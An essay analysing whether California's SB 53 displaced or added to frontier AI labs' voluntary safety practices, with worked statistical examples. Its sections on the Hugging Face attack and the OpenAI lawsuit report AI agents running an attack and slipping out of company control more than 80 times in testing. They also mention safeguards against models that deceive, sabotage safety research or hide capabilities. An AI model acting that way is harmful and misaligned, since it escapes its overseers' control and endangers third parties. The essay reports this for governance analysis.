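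The change is more plausibly a relabelling than the pause is. Anthropic had published a legal framework covering all three subjects two months earlier, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and some cyberattacks. Anthropic could remove the subjects from one document because the legal framework now covered them.

The two documents could read the same even if Anthropic has cut some of its nuclear and cyber testing, so comparing them may not show whether any safety work has been lost.

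The definitions support the relabelling explanation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, from July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic said it would address statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. A radiological bomb that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

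A less comforting explanation is that researchers now leave nuclear and cyber testing to the compliance team. But Anthropic remained interested in cyber risk in general. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company later listed large-scale discovery of software flaws as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk it wanted the law to address. As evidence, Anthropic cited its model Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser.

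A company can lobby about a risk while testing for it less, so lobbying doesn't prove that the work continued. But it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic removed cyber risk from its policy because it thought the risk was small. The removal also shows a practical benefit of the law, because Anthropic can't stop reporting on a risk on California's list just by removing it from its voluntary policy.

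### Are Risk Reports and the Roadmap new work?

Version 3.0 added two kinds of document. The first is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes a single model, a Risk Report gives Anthropic's view of the overall danger from all the models it offers to the public and some it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must also say where its safeguards fall short of its own recommendations for the industry and describe any significant departures from the practices in the previous report.

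The reports seem to add to what the law requires, though probably by less than their length suggests. Williams and Freund note that their contents appear broadly consistent with what labs are already expected to tell regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code. Anthropic already has to do some of the analysis for California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk. The voluntary part is extending that analysis and publishing it.

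This could be crowding in. In an invented example, the law requires Anthropic to do 6 new units of work on internal risks. With that analysis finished, a public report takes only 2 more units, so Anthropic voluntarily prepares one that it would not have prepared from scratch. The displacement rate would be −2 ÷ 6, or about −0.33.

Anthropic says instead that the idea for its Risk Reports came from a May 2025 report on its safeguards, which it found useful for understanding its own risks as well as for explaining them. SB 53 became law four months later. The law may therefore have played no part in the Risk Reports' appearance in 2026, in which case they are additional to the law but not a result of it. But the safeguards report covered much less than a Risk Report, so the law could still have influenced how far Anthropic extended the idea.

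Anthropic has since weakened some details and strengthened others. Version 3.0 gave unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but since July 2026 Anthropic has promised only that at least 200 employees will receive them. It said that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The July 2026 version also requires Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, each time it removes something from the public report. Both changes are small, and neither is obviously connected to SB 53.

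The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is to develop a way of attacking Anthropic's safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them.

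The Roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report its progress and to try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to meet it. Anthropic says it borrowed the idea of public, nonbinding targets partly from the transparency laws it had been campaigning for, and that the Roadmap goes into much more detail than those laws require. This is one of the few places where a lab links a voluntary practice to the approach behind SB 53, although Anthropic had itself promoted that approach.

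Whether the Roadmap replaced stronger commitments is a matter of judgement. A promise to pause until security is good enough creates more pressure than a goal the company can miss with some embarrassment, but an impossible promise may create little pressure. Williams and Freund think the Roadmap has considerable value, though they point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would also have liked commitments on staffing or spending. A staffing commitment would have helped researchers measure displacement by letting the public see whether the safety teams grew or shrank.

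### Do independent scores show a change?

Several organisations grade labs on safety, and grades from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 could in principle show whether practice improved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, published a few weeks before the law took effect, in November 2025, compares how labs set their risk thresholds.

The labs started from very different frameworks. Under its framework, Meta would release a model at moderate risk, hold it back at high risk and stop developing it at critical risk. Google DeepMind said it would identify its thresholds through "ongoing analysis" and expected them to change, but its framework did not explain how that analysis worked. A follow-up could check whether Meta still promised to stop development, or whether Google DeepMind had explained its analysis.

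A simple rise in grades would be harder to interpret, because assessors depend heavily on what labs publish and SB 53 makes labs publish more. Suppose a lab has had a good procedure for handling incidents since 2024 but has never described it publicly, so an assessor gives it 1 out of 5 in 2025. The lab then describes the same procedure in the framework SB 53 requires and gets 4. The public has learned something useful, but the lab's safety work hasn't changed.

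Conversely, a lab might cut research that no assessor had seen while improving every document that affects its grade. Scores could distinguish these cases only if assessors graded practice and disclosure separately, asked the same questions in both years, and relied on evidence from inside the labs. Even then, assessors would have to account for EU rules, which were changing the same labs over the same months.

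### The first complaint under SB 53

The first public test of the law came about five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

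The Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. Because SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own framework, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in tests. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so relied on indirect tests and expert judgement.

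Critics were not convinced. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, Nolan reports. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world in completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

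The dispute provides little evidence that SB 53 replaced voluntary safety work. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI skipped safeguards it had promised, but pressure to catch up with Anthropic in AI coding would be a more likely cause than SB 53, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep them. If OpenAI was right, it did everything it had meant to do but had described it in a confusing sentence.

Because SB 53 had made the framework binding, the complaint gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason to examine every condition in it. In the separate legal document it published in May, OpenAI described safeguards in general terms, saying it would choose "appropriate" measures based on a model's capability and how it would be released. It did not specify protections against deception for the upper cyber tiers, so a similar complaint would now have less text to rely on.

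This fits the prediction that liability makes labs promise less, but it is only one example. Another good explanation is that OpenAI wrote the document as a short public summary for two jurisdictions, which would naturally leave out detail. The Preparedness Framework still exists, and the wording doesn't show whether OpenAI applied its safeguards less often after May.

### Did California use SB 53 against OpenAI?

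California brought its first major safety case against a frontier lab in November 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

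Some of the accusations against OpenAI sound like breaches of SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. But the front page of the complaint lists two older laws, California's unfair competition law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and its public nuisance law. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the penalties for breaking SB 53 are in a different section, 22757.15.

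The case therefore does not appear to depend on SB 53, although the new law could still be relevant. The unfair competition law forbids any unlawful business practice, so the state can use a breach of another statute to prove its case. But an internal policy is not necessarily the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

The older laws offer the state more of the remedies it wants than SB 53 does. Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 mainly offers fines, and the Hugging Face hack may not have counted as a critical safety incident under it.

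OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. It said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. These are among the most substantial changes any lab announced in 2026. They are probably additional safety work, but the attack is a better explanation for them than the law, which had already been in force for six months when the attack happened.

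States with no such law also put pressure on OpenAI. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company about the attack. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was actually isolated. Iowa has not passed a frontier safety act. If its attorney general could press OpenAI for answers, California's could have done the same without SB 53.

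OpenAI also had obligations to California apart from SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing reporting by Politico, says that Bonta approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model. OpenAI may have made some of its 2026 changes to satisfy that agreement, and someone comparing its practices before and after SB 53 could easily credit the law with them.

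Private groups have also turned to the older laws, since only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders about the dangers of AI. It quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover, and the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly.

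The lawsuit gives labs a new reason to be less frank. Anthropic, for example, has promised to say in its Risk Reports when it considers the risks from its own models significant, and a plaintiff could quote that admission in court. If the reports become vaguer in 2027, SB 53 and the fear of lawsuits under much older laws will both be possible causes.

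## What would a lab have to show to prove that a law displaced its practices?

Suppose a lab tells legislators that SB 53 made it cut its outside red-team exercises, in which hired outsiders try to make a model misbehave, from 12 a year to 7. The claim could be true, but nobody could confirm it from published documents. To prove that the law displaced a useful practice, the lab would have to show that:

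1. it was running the exercises before the law, or had funded and scheduled them;
2. it stopped them, cut them back or cancelled them afterwards;
3. the law caused the cut, rather than competition, cost, a better method or a change of leadership;
4. whatever replaced the exercises protects people less;
5. it could not reasonably have kept the exercises and obeyed the law.

A lab that proves the first three has shown a displacement rate above zero. To argue that the law did harm, it must also prove the other two. Otherwise, the test it dropped may have been unnecessary, or the lab may have dropped it to save money and blamed the state.

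### The records

Five kinds of internal record would help, and each can mislead.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | When the lab set money aside for the exercises and when it withdrew it | Money can move between teams while the work stays the same |
| Staff hours | Whether testers moved to compliance work | Staff may log the same task under a new heading |
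| Computing time given to safety tests | How much testing the lab ran | Tests get cheaper, and new models cost more to run |
| Dated plans | What the lab intended before the law | Labs often plan more than they do |
| Decision memos written at the time | Why the lab made the cut | The author may give the reason managers wanted to hear |

The memos matter most because the other records show that something changed but not why. A March 2026 memo cancelling five exercises because the staff who run them must write California's risk summaries would be strong evidence. The same explanation would be much weaker evidence if a lab wrote it in December 2026 while preparing to fight a new bill.

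The date of a plan matters too. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives January 7, 2025 as the date legislators proposed the bill, almost nine months before it became law. A plan from November 2025 is a poor baseline because a lab could have scheduled 12 exercises it never expected to hold, then cancelled five and blamed SB 53. A signed contract with an outside red team is better evidence than a slide listing next year's goals, because breaking a contract has consequences.

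Public documents are a weak substitute for these records, even when a lab publishes a history of its changes. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned a 2023 promise about its next safety level. A marked-up PDF linked from Anthropic's version-history page discussed the change, but the page itself did not explicitly highlight it, so someone who read only the summaries would have missed it.

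SB 53 creates some useful records. Transparency reports must disclose whether third-party evaluators took part in a risk assessment (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so outsiders can track their involvement across releases. Labs must also keep redacted material for five years (Glassman, *California's SB 53*), which would let an investigator see what a lab had removed from its reports. But both duties began in 2026, so for earlier years outsiders have to rely on system cards, where labs chose what to include. If reports mention more outside evaluators in 2026 than in 2025, labs may be listing them more carefully rather than using more of them.

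### Ruling out other causes

Each explanation would leave different traces. If competition was the reason, the lab would probably have cancelled the exercises just before rushed launches, and its memos would mention a rival's release date. If the lab was short of money, it would have cut product testing and travel as well. If it had found a better method, it would have started using it before dropping the old one. A new head of safety might have ended the exercises along with the previous head's other projects. If SB 53 was the cause, the lab should have made the cuts around filing dates, and the people who ran the exercises should have started logging those hours under compliance.

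Comparisons can help to separate these causes.

Developers with $500 million or less in yearly revenue are exempt from SB 53's heavier duties, so their practices give some idea of what larger labs would have done without those duties. However, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that the law's incident and whistleblower rules bind frontier developers of every size. Comparing smaller labs with larger ones can therefore measure only the effect of the heavier duties, not of the whole law. Smaller labs also have fewer staff and customers, and may respond differently to a bad quarter.

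A growing lab may offer a fairer comparison. Because the threshold depends on the previous calendar year's revenue, a lab that passes $500 million takes on the heavier duties the following January. Researchers could compare its records from before and after that date with those of labs that the duties covered throughout.

The laws' different start dates help separate the effects of one duty from another within the same lab. New York's act and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later. If outside red-teaming fell in 2026 and then held steady through 2028, Illinois's audits are unlikely to have displaced it. The dates don't create a group of unregulated labs for comparison, because the same companies operate in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three acts a de facto national standard.

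A lab could compare the practices a law covers with those it doesn't. SB 53, for example, doesn't cover tests of whether a chatbot is safe for children. If a lab cut those tests as sharply as its bioweapons tests, a general cut in safety spending looks like a more likely cause than the law. But under the multitask model, a law can draw people away from this kind of uncovered work. If that happened, the law also caused the fall in child-safety testing, which then can't serve as a benchmark. A better benchmark is work that shares the lab's budget but not its safety staff, such as checking whether a customer-service product gives correct refunds.

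### A worked comparison

Bennear compared chemical plants with and without a planning duty, using a method economists call difference-in-differences. The same arithmetic works for labs. In this invented example, SB 53's heavier duties cover one lab and not the other.

| | Year before the law | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered lab | 12 exercises | 7 exercises | −5 |
| Uncovered lab | 10 exercises | 8 exercises | −2 |

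The uncovered lab cut two exercises without being subject to the heavier duties, so the method assumes that the covered lab would have cut two anyway. The estimated effect of the law is:

(7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −5 + 2 = −3

The law therefore reduced the number of exercises by three, and something else reduced it by two. Someone who compared only the covered lab's figures from before and after the law would have attributed the whole drop of five to the law.

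The estimate assumes that without the law, both labs would have changed by the same number of exercises. If they had instead changed by the same percentage, the covered lab would have cut 20%, as the uncovered lab did, which is 2.4 exercises, and the estimate would fall to 2.6. Records from earlier years would help to test the assumption. If the covered lab had already been cutting two exercises a year before the law, from 16 to 14 to 12, while the uncovered lab stayed at 10, there would be little reason to expect the two labs to change by the same amount afterwards.

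Three other problems can change the answer by more than this. The table shows how many lost exercises the law would really have caused if each problem were present.

| What the simple comparison missed | Exercises lost because of the law |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| The covered lab expected the law and had already cut 2 exercises in the year before it | 5 |
| The law's lighter duties cost the uncovered lab 1 exercise | 4 |
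| EU duties that only the covered lab has cost it 2 exercises | 1 |

Anticipating a law can also make the estimate too high. If a lab held extra exercises in 2025 to prepare its compliance framework, that year's total of 12 was unusually high. Moving the baseline to 2024 does not solve the problem, because labs spent much of that year arguing over SB 1047. There may be no year in which the large labs had voluntary policies and no reason to expect a law.

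The effect of EU rules is just as hard to isolate. The EU Code's call for outside evaluation might have led labs to keep some exercises that they would otherwise have dropped because of SB 53. The comparison would then understate the effect of SB 53 alone.

### Too few labs for statistics

Even without these complications, chance could produce an estimate of three. If the yearly counts varied like independent random events, the estimate's standard deviation would be √(12 + 7 + 10 + 8), or about 6, which is twice the estimate. Labs plan their exercises, so the real variation is probably smaller, but two labs and two years are too few to show how much smaller.

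*Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) explains that one affected group yields only one estimate, which leaves researchers little basis for judging its uncertainty. The usual formulas understate this uncertainty. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a comparison of one affected unit with 100 unaffected ones when the true effect was zero. A standard test that should have had a false-positive rate of 5% had a rate of 84%. With five affected units, which is closer to the number of large frontier developers, the rate was still 15%.

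The formula estimates the affected unit's random variation from that unit alone. With a single observation, the estimate is zero, so almost any difference looks significant.

A more cautious approach gets the missing information from the unaffected units, or controls. If the uncovered labs' yearly changes ranged from −6 to +4, a change of −5 at the covered lab would be unremarkable. But in the version that Alvarez and colleagues recommend for small samples, a test with one affected unit can never give a p-value below 1 ÷ (number of controls + 1). With one uncovered lab, the lowest possible value is 0.5. They say that meeting the conventional 5% standard takes at least 20 controls, but Williams and Freund count only twelve companies of any size with a safety framework like Anthropic's.

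The approach also assumes that affected and unaffected labs vary in the same way, which is doubtful when one lab has thousands of employees and another has eighty.

A lab could instead supply a long series of its own figures, such as monthly hours spent on red-teaming since 2023, and show that they changed abruptly when compliance work began. Such methods need few or no comparison labs, but they require many months of data from before the law and a pattern stable enough to predict the months that follow. A lab that doubles its staff in a year and changes its testing tools every few months will struggle to show a stable pattern.

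So a statistical comparison could support a lab's claim or cast doubt on it, but couldn't prove it alone. The lab would have to rely mainly on the calendars, hours and memos.

### Whether the replacement protects less

A fall from 12 exercises to 7 may be an improvement. Anthropic hopes that more automated red-teaming will outperform its bug bounty programme. A lab that achieved this could drop several human exercises and still learn more about its models.

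Running both methods on the same model would be a fairer test than comparing the number of flaws each found in different years, because a newer model may have more flaws or fewer. The lab could also plant known weaknesses in a test version and see which method catches more of them. In a hypothetical test, outside red-teamers might find 14 of 20 planted weaknesses and the automated system 17, but only the red-teamers might find the two that would let a novice make a nerve agent. A lab claiming harm would then have a good case even though the automated system found more weaknesses.

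If compliance documents replaced the exercises, the lab would have to compare the exercises with whatever changed because of those documents. A risk summary protects no one if nobody acts on it, but it might be worth more than an exercise if it leads a manager to restrict access to an unreleased model.

### Whether the lab could have kept both

A large lab will find it hard to prove that a law displaced its voluntary practices, because it could usually have hired people to continue them. It would need to show that it tried and failed to recruit testers or hire outside help, or that more staff would not have relieved the shortage. A company with a dozen safety employees that has just become a large frontier developer would have a stronger case.

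The lab would also have to show that the law's paperwork, rather than its own, took up the time. Karnofsky (2026) warns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his account of Anthropic's rewritten policy, that a company's own voluntary policies can divert safety-minded staff from what should be their top priorities, because those staff often do the work the policies create. If a tester spent 200 hours on Anthropic's public Risk Reports and 40 on California's summaries, most of that time went to work Anthropic chose to do.

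A lab's earlier statements can count against its claim that a law displaced a practice. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Anthropic could still find later that the law left it no room to keep some practice, but it would have to explain what had changed since December 2025.

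A law can displace voluntary research even if the lab could have afforded both the research and compliance. For example, a manager might cut unaudited research because the law has made audits matter more for promotion. In that case the lab shares the blame, and ordering it to keep the research might be a better remedy than repealing the law.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. If its stated reasons are accurate, SB 53 did not cause the removal, even though this is the change someone would most naturally cite as evidence that the law displaced a lab's practices.

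A lab would have to show that the practice existed. Anthropic's promise to pause existed on paper, but its strength is disputed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that his own writing had always allowed for escape clauses, though he concedes in the post itself that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a binding commitment. No pause had ever taken place, so a lab could show only that a promise was lost.

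**Did it stop?** Yes. Version 3.0 removed it.

Anthropic did not give SB 53 as a reason for easing its safety restrictions, and it complained that governments had done too little. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after legislators proposed SB 53, so he could in principle have been anticipating the law. But Anthropic had already widened its escape clause in October 2024, before the bill existed, and neither he nor the company gave the bill as a reason when explaining the change. If an internal memo from early 2025 showed that someone at Anthropic thought a coming law made the pause unnecessary, that would be a reason to reconsider whether the law displaced the pause.

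**Does the replacement protect less?** This remains open. Williams and Freund think that the new Risk Reports help to compensate for the lost promise.

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could not have kept its old policy alongside the new Roadmap, because teams would not have known whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make risks very low. That conflict is between two voluntary plans. SB 53 required only that Anthropic publish a framework and follow it, and a framework containing a promise to pause would have met that requirement. The legal penalty for breaking such a promise might have deterred Anthropic from making one, but the company has not said that it did.

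### Who could check a claim?

An outside auditor with access to internal records would be best placed to check a lab's claim that a law displaced its practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors governance records, interviews with staff, and information on how a lab divides its computing power. These would provide much of the evidence such a claim needs.

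Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the lab, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor checking a displacement claim would have to take some of the lab's records on trust.

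Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the job of Illinois's auditors as checking compliance, so they will not be looking for displacement. A lab can drop a voluntary practice that isn't in its framework and still comply. An auditor might notice the change while going through staff records, but has no duty to report it.

Few labs have committed to having anyone inside the company track its practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found almost no provision for internal audit in published frameworks. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, for one sentence that places its framework under the company's general audit procedures. OpenAI's framework requires outside checks of its security controls but does not commit the company to an audit of whether it follows the framework.

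State agencies know less than an auditor would, and can do little with what they learn. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that, for catastrophic risks, the California Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. These limits apply at least as strongly when a lab has quietly dropped a voluntary test.

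By January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must begin publishing yearly reports on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). The incident reports will be anonymized, so readers won't be able to match them to changes at a particular lab.

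Employees would often be the first to know that a law had displaced a lab's safety practices, but SB 53 may not protect those who report it. An employee who complains that researchers now spend their days on paperwork may be reporting neither a substantial danger nor a breach of the act. LawAI also notes that the maximum penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for most other breaches.

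The outside red-teamers in the example would know how many exercises the lab had cancelled. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower rules while amending the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that legislators cut protection for third-party evaluators at the last minute, and that labs can use non-disclosure agreements to stop evaluators from taking concerns to a regulator.

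### The problem of interested testimony

Outsiders can check little of what labs do, so most evidence of displacement will come from the labs themselves. Labs have reasons to exaggerate displacement in some settings and conceal it in others.

A lab lobbying against a bill has an incentive to say that the last law hurt safety. That argument might persuade more legislators than a complaint about compliance costs, which persuades few. Companies will have an obvious occasion to make it at the 2027 hearings on AB 1 and SB 27. A lab could make the claim honestly and still mislead, for example by describing three exercises it lost but not the eight it gained elsewhere.

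At other times, the same lab has good reasons to keep quiet. Customers and job applicants may care only that it cut its safety work, whatever the reason. If the lost practice was in the lab's compliance framework, admitting the loss could also mean admitting a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only for practices outside the framework can a lab blame SB 53 with little legal risk, so those are the losses the public is likely to hear about.

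Companies that supported the law have another reason not to report that it displaced their own practices. If Anthropic's managers found that the law had pulled researchers away from better work, publishing this would embarrass the company and help its opponents. The lack of such a report from Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that no displacement occurred.

Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interests. A report from Anthropic that SB 53 had displaced research, or from a trade group that had fought the bill that it had displaced none, would be stronger evidence than the reverse. Karnofsky's account partly qualifies because he admits faults in a kind of policy he had helped design, though he was also defending its replacement. Detail also helps because an investigator can check it. A lab could, for example, name five cancelled exercises, their dates and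 the people who would have run them.

SB 53's ban on materially false statements may discourage the most blatant lies, such as a claim that the law forced a lab to stop testing its models for bioweapons risks. A lab that had only misjudged why it stopped testing could rely on the law's good-faith exemption.

### The same burden on the law's supporters

Someone who says SB 53 added to safety has just as much to prove. They have to show that the work is new, that the lab is really doing it, that the law caused it, that it protects people, and that the lab did not cut something equally valuable to make room for it.

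Economists call this the problem of additionality, and it comes up wherever someone pays for or requires good behaviour. A government that subsidizes research wants to know whether companies did more of it or used the money for projects they had already planned. Even if they spent more, the extra spending may have produced no extra discoveries, so evaluators try to measure spending and results separately. Carbon offsets are a closer parallel to the labs' case. Paying a landowner to spare a forest prevents no logging if the landowner never meant to cut it down, and the landowner, who knows those intentions best, has a financial interest in how they are reported.

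Several changes that supporters might credit to SB 53 fail this test on the available evidence. Anthropic's compliance framework mostly restates existing practice, the idea for its Risk Reports predates the law, and the Hugging Face attack better explains OpenAI's new safeguards.

The same comparison can also weaken a claim that the law increased red-teaming. Suppose the covered lab had gone from 12 exercises to 15 while the uncovered lab went from 10 to 14. A supporter of the law could truthfully say that the covered lab's outside red-teaming had risen by a quarter since the law passed. But the estimate is (15 − 12) − (14 − 10) = −1, so the covered lab may have done one exercise fewer than it would have without the law. With only two labs, that estimate is no more reliable than the loss of three, and an opponent who cited it as proof of displacement would also be reading too much into the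 numbers.
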